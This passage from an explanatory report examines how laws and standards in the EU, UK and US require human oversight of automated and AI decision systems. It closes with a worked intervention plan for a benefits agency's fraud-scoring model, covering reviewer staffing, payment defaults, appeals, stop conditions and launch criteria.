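This figure is below the threshold, but an overseer may still judge the selection fair. There are so few applicants that inviting one more woman would raise the figure to 100%, which makes it weak evidence either way. The overseer must also follow discrimination law, which relies less on such statistics.

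People can also trust a system too little. A provider worried about fines for automation bias could design its software to encourage overrides. At the benefits agency, even a tiny rate of wrong overrides would add more errors than the overseers correct. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted such errors to keep people in charge. Accepting them might be reasonable when an override only delays a decision, but not when it takes away someone's income.

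They also identify a gap in the definition of high-risk systems. A provider can decide that a system on the Act's list poses no significant risk, for example because it only checks decisions that people have already made and is not meant to influence them without proper human review. Article 14 would then not apply, even though automation bias may lead a person to change a sound decision because the software disagrees. The provider must document its reasoning and give it to authorities on request, but it needs no prior approval.

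### Standards that are still drafts

Technical standards could make these duties more precise. A provider that follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

The European standard on human oversight was still a draft in summer 2026, when BSI, Britain's standards body, published *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard contains terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for providers, and applies to all sectors. The requirements are the most useful part for auditors, who can check whether a provider meets them. But the standard's focus on providers means it will probably do little about understaffed deployers.

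The international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, also reached the draft stage. Germany's standards body accepted comments on it until 16 February 2026 (DIN, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025). The draft offers guidance and extends an earlier specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS, *ISO/IEC DIS 42105*, 2025).

The earlier specification is about whether people can control an automated AI system. It covers whether they can observe the system's state, how control passes between system and person, what resources that transfer takes, and how to verify all this. An auditor could turn these topics into tests that Article 14 does not require, such as timing a handover or asking overseers which mode the system is in.

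Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standard refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with new findings. They say experiments testing each oversight arrangement could be a "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers will require such expensive tests for every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper, but would have the weaknesses auditors know from other checklists.

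### When a decision counts as human

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to systems with fixed rules as well as AI. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can request human intervention and contest the decision.

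An organisation might add a person to the process to avoid the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores banks use when deciding on loans. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, under the ruling, a decision can count as automated if the score largely determines it, even when someone at the bank can decide otherwise. An organisation could therefore meet all the oversight duties in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

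In a 2025 paper that expressly gives no legal interpretation, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls human oversight *meaningful* if the person actively improves the quality of decisions, and *effective* if their involvement improves outcomes, for example by preventing harm. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effectiveness from earlier research: overseers need a means of intervening, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role.

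An auditor can check the first two fairly easily. Freedom and intentions are harder to verify because they depend on what managers reward. The police in Durham, England, used software called HART to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers formally made the decisions, but in practice they often followed the software. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were acting on its own when people rely heavily on its recommendations.

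The paper suggests that, where there is time, overseers record their own decision before they see the system's. The organisation could then count how often they switch to the system's answer, and how often that answer was wrong when they did. These counts would give the courts some of the data that Laux and Ruschemeier expect them to lack.

The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

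### Driverless vehicles in California and the UK

California sets some time limits, but they concern emergencies. Assembly Bill 1777 gives robotaxi companies 30 seconds to connect first responders to a person. It also lets emergency officials send a company a message marking an area that its cars must leave or avoid, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to do so.

Both limits address problems from the San Francisco power cut, but the first applies only to how long it takes to reach a person. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move a car that is blocking an ambulance.

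California requires companies to define the *operational design domain*, the roads, weather and other conditions in which a car can drive itself. Under the driverless-testing rules that the state adopted in 2018, companies had to maintain a communication link with each car and train their remote operators. The rules didn't set a ratio of staff to cars or a time limit for answering a car's request for help, so a company could comply without enough staff to help its cars during a power cut.

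Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car that may ask someone inside to take over must give them enough time to prepare, and must cope safely if they do not respond. The Act sets no minimum number of seconds, but Uber's test car failed to give enough time. When nobody inside the car is in charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting problems and responding to them. A company whose helpers only answer requests, as Waymo's do, would probably need another way to detect a car that is in trouble but has not asked for help.

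Most of this was not yet in force at the start of 2026. The government planned to open a permit scheme for driverless passenger services that spring and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. Under the UK's code of practice for trials, a test vehicle needs a driver or operator, inside or outside it, who is ready and able to take control. That is stricter than remote assistance, in which the helper cannot drive the car. But the crash in Tempe happened because Vasquez, who was also able to take control, was not ready to do so.

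### High-impact AI in US agencies

The main rules for US federal agencies are in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as *high-impact* if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had one year to put minimum safeguards in place and were to stop using systems that lacked them, unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

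The memorandum requires an agency to test such a system and assess its impact before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, arrange suitable human oversight and let those affected appeal. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm. The memorandum does not bind state agencies or private companies, so a state benefits office would need its own rules.

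Agencies can run limited pilots without meeting all of these requirements. This exemption makes sense when the aim is to find common faults, but a small pilot will probably include no rare cases, so its success is weak evidence that an agency can do without the safeguards.

### Why so few numbers

| Rules | Share of failures to catch | Time limit for intervention | Number of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
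| EU AI Act, Article 14 | None | None | Two people, for remote biometric identification only |
| California's 2026 emergency rules | None | 30 seconds to reach a person; two minutes to redirect the fleet | None |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | None | Enough time for the user to take over | None |
| US Memorandum M-25-21 | None | None | None |

There are good reasons for leaving most of this table empty. A person may have two seconds to stop a car and two weeks to correct a benefit decision, so no single time limit could suit both. The EDPS argues that no one model of oversight fits every system. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that prescribing the same measures for every use would miss important differences between workplaces. Research is also moving faster than legislation, so a rule based on today's findings could force companies to keep using a method that no longer works.

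A legal requirement to meet a fixed detection rate would be especially easy to abuse. If overseers had to catch 90% of planted failures, a company could plant obvious ones. Airport screeners can score better on planted weapons than on real prohibited items even when nobody is trying to inflate the result. Small organisations would also struggle to pay for tests large enough to prove a low miss rate.

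These arguments count against setting one number for everyone, but a law could still require each organisation to set its own detection rate, response time and staffing level before it starts using a system, explain why they are sufficient, and test whether it meets them. Article 9 already requires something similar for the performance of the AI system. Extending it to overseers would partly meet Green's demand that agencies prove by experiment that oversight works. The EDPS also sees an urgent need for standard ways of measuring oversight.

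Organisations would be tempted to set themselves easy targets. A regulator could check for this by comparing the targets of similar organisations. If a company allowed ten minutes to respond to a stopped car, for example, the regulator could ask why its competitors need only one.

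## Writing an intervention plan for one use: a worked example

An *intervention plan* is a written account of which failures in one intended use need a person to step in, who acts, how fast and by what means. In it, an organisation can set its own detection rate, response time and staffing level.

This example plan is for an invented benefits agency, smaller than the one in the opening example. It pays 167,000 households £400 a month, or about two million payments a year. A model scores every payment a week before payday and flags 1% of them as possible fraud. The software currently suspends those payments without a person's approval.

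Two real agencies have suspended payments before confirming that the claimants were ineligible. In 2025, HMRC, the UK tax authority, used airline data to look for people who had moved abroad but still received Child Benefit, and suspended 23,794 claims. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), 59% of the claimants were eligible or had employment records that cleared them, and 38% were ineligible. In December 2020, California's unemployment agency hired a contractor to score nearly 10 million claims for fraud. The agency stopped payments on 1.1 million of them without warning, and at least 600,000 of those were legitimate, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*.

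### Intended use and excluded cases

Under the plan, the model may only look for monthly payments to established claimants that may no longer be due. Caseworkers check three kinds of payment by other means:

- first payments on new claims, because the agency has not yet confirmed who the claimant is
- backdated lump sums, because one mistake can cost thousands of pounds
- payments to self-employed people, whose income records arrive months late

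California's losses show why the first two need stricter treatment. *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (California State Auditor, 2021) reports that the state's agency removed a safeguard against paying people whose identity it had not confirmed, which contributed to $1 billion in suspicious payments. Backdating claims attracted fraud because the first payment could total several thousand dollars. Fraudulent claims fell sharply once the agency stopped backdating automatically.

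The third exclusion covers a known gap in the data. HMRC's flight records made some people in Northern Ireland look like emigrants because they had flown out of the UK and come home across the land border with Ireland. HMRC now leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travel to Ireland.

BCG, a consultancy, advises companies to write down what a system should not do as well as what it should. Reviewers tend to check whether an output is accurate but overlook whether it fits the system's purpose. The advice is based on the firm's experience with clients, not on a measured effect, but it takes little effort to follow.

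### Failures that need a person

| Failure | Who should notice | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model flags a payment that is due | Reviewer | Two working days before payday | Clear the flag |
| Faulty data produce flags in bulk | Data team, from an automatic count | Same day | Stop the model and withdraw the batch |
| A reviewer suspends a payment that is due | Claimant, by appealing | Two working days after the appeal | A second reviewer restores it |
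| A reversal does not reach the bank | Payments team, from a daily list | Next working day | Pay by hand |
| The model overlooks payments that should stop | Caseworkers, from a random sample | Monthly | Correct the model |

The list will be incomplete, as NATS's tests were, so the agency also needs ways to notice unlisted failures. Each month, staff reconstruct 50 randomly chosen cases from start to finish. When someone with a flagged payment calls, telephone staff record the reason. Anyone can also report a problem that fits no category.

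HMRC's best warning was the rise in calls, from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 1,131 two weeks later, or from 4% to 13% of open enquiries. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, and did not see the need to act until mid-October. Total complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, so an agency that watched only that total would have missed the problem.

### How long a household can wait

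The time budget depends on the households with the least money. In 2024, 22% of UK adults in households with incomes below £15,000 a year had no savings, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Savings and debt*. Among low-income households with savings below £1,500, 80% had gone without essentials.

A two-week delay is already too long for many families. During the US government shutdown in November 2025, millions of households waited more than two weeks for food benefits. Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, found that 72% of those it surveyed lacked enough food or money for basic needs. Many would have been short of money anyway, but in Propel's *December 2025 Pulse Survey* (2025), households whose payments had been late still reported sharply worse outcomes after the money arrived.

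The plan therefore doesn't make the household wait past payday. Reviewers have only the week between the model's score and the payment, less two working days for an appeal. If that is too little time, as it was between the Uber software's warning and the crash in Tempe, the agency can easily run the model earlier, but the older data will lead to more wrong flags.

### Five reviewers and one bad week

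A review takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer has about 1,400 hours a year for reviews after leave, training and meetings.

2,000,000 × 1% × 20 minutes ≈ 6,700 hours a year

5 reviewers × 1,400 hours = 7,000 hours a year

Five reviewers are just enough. In an average week, they receive about 385 flags, which take 128 hours, and have 135 hours available.

Suppose an employer files its payroll data twice, so that thousands of people seem to have doubled their income. The week's flags triple to about 1,150 and take 385 hours to review. The reviewers still have only 135 hours, so they reach about 400 cases and leave 750 unreviewed. With six or seven spare hours in a normal week, they would need about nine months to clear the backlog.

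Tripling is a mild surge compared with what California's agency faced in the summer of 2020, when it sent an average of 24,000 claims a day to staff who could process about 2,000 a day by hand. The backlog reached 1.7 million claims that September.

The agency could have nine or ten trained people on standby for such a week, but removing the cause would be cheaper. Most of the extra flags come from one fault, so one person who finds the duplicate file can withdraw those flags together, much as Waymo can now mark a whole district as having no power.

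### What happens to the cases nobody has reviewed

The choice of default matters mainly in the bad week, because in an average week reviewers finish before payday. Suppose that 40% of the usual flags concern payments that should stop, that the duplicate file adds only wrong flags, and that reviewers take cases in random order and make no mistakes. Then in about 650 of the 750 cases they do not reach, the household is owed the money, and in about 100 it is not.

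| Default | Households that are owed the money | Payments that should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment unless a reviewer has cleared it | 650 receive nothing on payday | None go out |
| Write to the claimant, and hold later payments if no reply comes within a month | All 1,000 are paid on payday; if one in ten does not reply, 100 miss a later payment | About 150 go out, costing £60,000 |
| Pay unless a reviewer has decided to suspend | All 1,000 are paid | About 100 go out, costing £40,000 |

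The choice determines who bears the burden of a false alarm. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) classifies welfare systems partly by whether the state, the recipient or both bear that burden. Holding the payments would save the agency £40,000, some of which it might recover later anyway, but it would also withhold £260,000 that the agency owes to 650 households, many with no savings.

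In the plan's safe state, payment therefore continues until a person has reviewed the case. Stopping is not always safe, as San Francisco's blocked junctions showed. California reached a similar conclusion in July 2021, when it began paying people while they waited for eligibility interviews instead of withholding the money until afterwards.

The serious objection to this default is that fraudsters could learn to exploit it, perhaps by flooding the agency with suspicious claims so that reviewers cannot keep up. The excluded cases limit this risk, because a criminal with a new identity does not get the default, and an established claimant can gain only £400 a month. If the agency paid lump sums of £10,000, holding them for a few days would be easier to justify.

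HMRC's relaunched scheme uses a version of the second default. Claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends their payments, and another month after that before it decides. This is much better than suspending payments at once, but failing to reply is weak evidence of fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that legitimate claimants in California may have ignored requests because their benefits had already run out, or given up after failing to send their documents.

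If the agency never acted when claimants failed to reply, people could keep their benefits by ignoring its letters. The plan therefore lets a reviewer suspend a payment after two unanswered letters and an attempted phone call. The agency restores the payment as soon as the claimant makes contact and confirms their identity, and it does not record the failure to reply as fraud.

### Who reviews, with what evidence and authority

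HMRC told the National Audit Office that its staff, not software, made each decision to suspend, yet in most of the 23,794 cases the claimant was still eligible. Human review protects claimants only if the plan states what the reviewer has to check.

In HMRC's pilot, experienced staff searched payroll records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK, which removed 12% of the cases before anyone lost money. When those staff were not available for the full launch, HMRC used temporary workers, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The watchdog recommends reassessing an intervention's risks whenever the planned staff are unavailable. Under the agency's plan, if qualified reviewers are in short supply, the agency must reduce the number of flags rather than the number of checks.

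The reviewer compares three records that do not come from the model: employment data, the claimant's last contact with the agency, and any previous decision on the same question. Independent records like these helped the call workers in Allegheny County. The reviewer can choose "pay", "suspend" or "can't tell", and "can't tell" keeps the payment going while the agency requests more information. The Waymo helper in Austin answered "No" to a question that combined several others.

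A flag should also point to the specific discrepancy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated checks on US food benefits before payment. Using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags for specific discrepancies, because reviewers with only a risk score had to search each case for an error. The simulation assumed that 80% of the flags were right, which nobody has yet shown in practice, and that the AI could not detect a job the applicant had never disclosed. If better flags halved the review time, five reviewers could handle about 800 cases a week, which would still be too few for the bad week.

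Reviewers can clear any case without asking a manager, unlike some advisers in Polish job centres. Managers may not set targets for suspensions. Faas and colleagues found that experts overseeing an AI system wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities, so the agency gives each reviewer these rules on one page.

### Reversals and appeals

At Kenwood High School, police came even though reviewers had cancelled a false alert. California's unemployment agency had a similar problem reversing account freezes. In September 2020, it told Bank of America to freeze 344,000 benefit accounts, with no plan for releasing those that belonged to legitimate claimants. When it asked the bank to unfreeze them all in October, the bank refused to do so until the agency had verified each person. By 10 December, the agency had verified about 7,500 people. The California State Auditor also found that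 the agency had no central record of which accounts were frozen.

Under the plan, the agency keeps one list of every suspended payment, and the payment software reads that list directly. A reversal is complete when the bank confirms the money has arrived, not when a reviewer presses a button. Each morning, the payments team compares the list with the bank's records and pays any missing amounts by hand. The agency and the bank agree in advance on how to release a whole batch, including who may order it and what proof the bank needs.

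Some appeals will be justified even when reviewers work carefully. Of the 20,000 payments flagged each year, 12,000 are due. If reviewers wrongly suspend 5% of those, 600 households a year lose money they are owed. If reviewers also correctly suspend 7,200 payments, a quarter of all suspended households appeal, and each appeal takes an hour, the agency needs 1,950 hours a year for appeals, or two more people. The people who review appeals must not have worked on the original decision.

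The suspension letter gives the discrepancy, the document that would resolve it and a phone number. For travel to most European countries, HMRC sent claimants an untested 14-page form with 73 questions. It later let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone, which was faster but probably also let some ineligible people through. The agency accepts a phone call when its own records support what the claimant says, and otherwise requests a document.

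### Stop conditions and drills

Three conditions stop the model from flagging new payments:

- It produces more than 460 flags in a week.
- Its input data differ in source, dates or format from the data the agency approved.
- More than 70% of the flags reviewed in the past two weeks were wrong.

The first figure allows for chance variation. If flags arise independently, the weekly count has a standard deviation of √385, or about 20, so it would almost never exceed 460 by chance. But real flags cluster, for example when a school year ends, so the agency should adjust the limit after collecting a few months of data.

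The second condition is needed because a count can look normal when the data are wrong. HMRC's pilot used one year of travel records, but the full launch used five, which nobody had planned. The share of matches stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the launch.

Any reviewer or telephone supervisor can stop the model, but only one named manager can restart it. HMRC had no single person responsible for its scheme. In the two weeks from 13 October, as the problems became apparent, it opened another 9,839 enquiries, about 41% of the total. A limit agreed in advance could have spared many of those families an enquiry. Stopping too readily also costs money, since a week without the model would let through about 150 wrong payments, or £60,000.

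The agency tests these arrangements with drills twice a year, one of them during a holiday period. In each drill, a tester orders a stop without warning, replays the bad week on a copy of the system, and reverses a suspension on a dummy account to see when the money arrives. The agency added the holiday drill because of the NATS incident and the test reversal because of the PocketOS incident. It also plants 300 test cases a year among the reviewers' work and has someone blindly re-review 600 real ones. At 20 minutes per case, these checks take 300 of the roughly 330 spare hours that five reviewers have each year, so the agency needs a sixth reviewer.

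### Conditions for launch and withdrawal

The launch has three stages. For three months, the model scores real payments and reviewers examine its flags, but nothing happens to the claimants. The agency then acts on 50 flags a week, and a second person checks every decision. After that, it can at most double the weekly number every six weeks, once it knows the results of the previous batch, including appeals. HMRC's relaunch also began slowly, with 50 new cases a week and then 100. Its first launch had gone from 268 new cases a week to 5,240 in six weeks, although claimants had a month to reply.

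Amsterdam tested a model for welfare applications in similar stages. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, in a first test that had no consequences for applicants, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city reweighted the training data, which removed most of this difference, and used the model on real applications in 2023. It then showed new biases against women and Dutch citizens. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding applications that warranted investigation. The city shelved it that November.

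The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Project overview*, the model seemed to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and the test for bias was inconclusive. An agency that has not decided beforehand what counts as failure can argue for months about whether a model has failed.

The invented agency also has to choose a measure of fairness. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, Amsterdam's original model flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch had done nothing wrong. When the true rates of wrongdoing differ between groups, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen the other. The agency chooses the first measure, the share of innocent applicants who are flagged, because a wrongful investigation harms them. It will not launch its model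 if any group's rate is more than 1.25 times another's.

The last launch condition is financial. BCG recommends including review time in the business case from the start, so that a company can drop a project that no longer pays. The agency needs six reviewers and two appeals staff, who cost £360,000 a year at £45,000 each. If reviewers stop 90% of the 8,000 payments that should not go out, and each stopped payment saves one month's money, the agency saves £2.88 million, eight times the cost of the staff.

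With the same staff, the agency breaks even when 5% of its flags are right. The UK government usually expects counter-fraud work to save at least three times its cost, which would require 15% of flags to be right. The calculation leaves out the price of the software and the harm to wrongly suspended households. It also leaves out future savings, which can be large. HMRC's estimate of £60 million from about 9,500 ineligible claims comes to about £6,300 per claim.

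The agency withdraws the model if fewer than 15% of its flags are right over three months, if it breaks the fairness limit twice, or if reviewers miss more than 10% of planted cases after retraining. As part of the withdrawal, the agency re-examines every suspension still in force.

### Whether planning reduces harm

The evidence is limited. Gaube and colleagues, whose template covers many of the same points, write that the conditions for effective oversight are "yet to be understood". Amsterdam's first test probably protected some applicants from a biased model, but no comparable city skipped the test.

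HMRC's pilot and full launch are the closest thing to a comparison. In the pilot, which included the payroll check at the start, 54% of the cases HMRC investigated were ineligible. In the full launch, 38% were. The National Audit Office warns that the two figures are hard to compare, partly because HMRC later accepted less evidence from claimants.

HMRC ran the pilot, assessed the effects on different groups and sought approval from a cross-government board. But in May 2025, a workshop of operational, analytical and policy staff dropped the early payroll check and lengthened the form without formally assessing the risks. HMRC did not tell the board about either change before it approved the full launch that summer. Because a plan can protect people only while the organisation follows it, the agency's plan requires the named manager's approval and a new trial at 50 cases a week for any change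 to the data, staff, checks or letters.

### When not to automate

Some uses fail these conditions before launch. Before California introduced automated identity checks, its staff found one fraudulent claim for every 500 they examined closely. At that rate, the invented agency's 20,000 flags would include 40 wrong payments. Its reviewers would stop 36 of them and save £14,400, at a cost of £360,000.

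The agency should also leave the model out if it cannot hire qualified reviewers, if its bank cannot restore a payment quickly, or if caseworkers find just as many wrong payments without it. It could still use the model to decide who gets a reminder to report a change of circumstances, since a wrong reminder takes a household only a few minutes to deal with. HMRC finds that most Child Benefit fraud and error happens because people have not reported such changes.

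Fixing an earlier step can make the model unnecessary. California's Legislative Analyst's Office advised the legislature to reject the contract for the scoring software, partly because the state now checked people's identities when they applied. The office later noted that legitimate claimants had gone weeks without payment before their accounts were unfrozen (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022).
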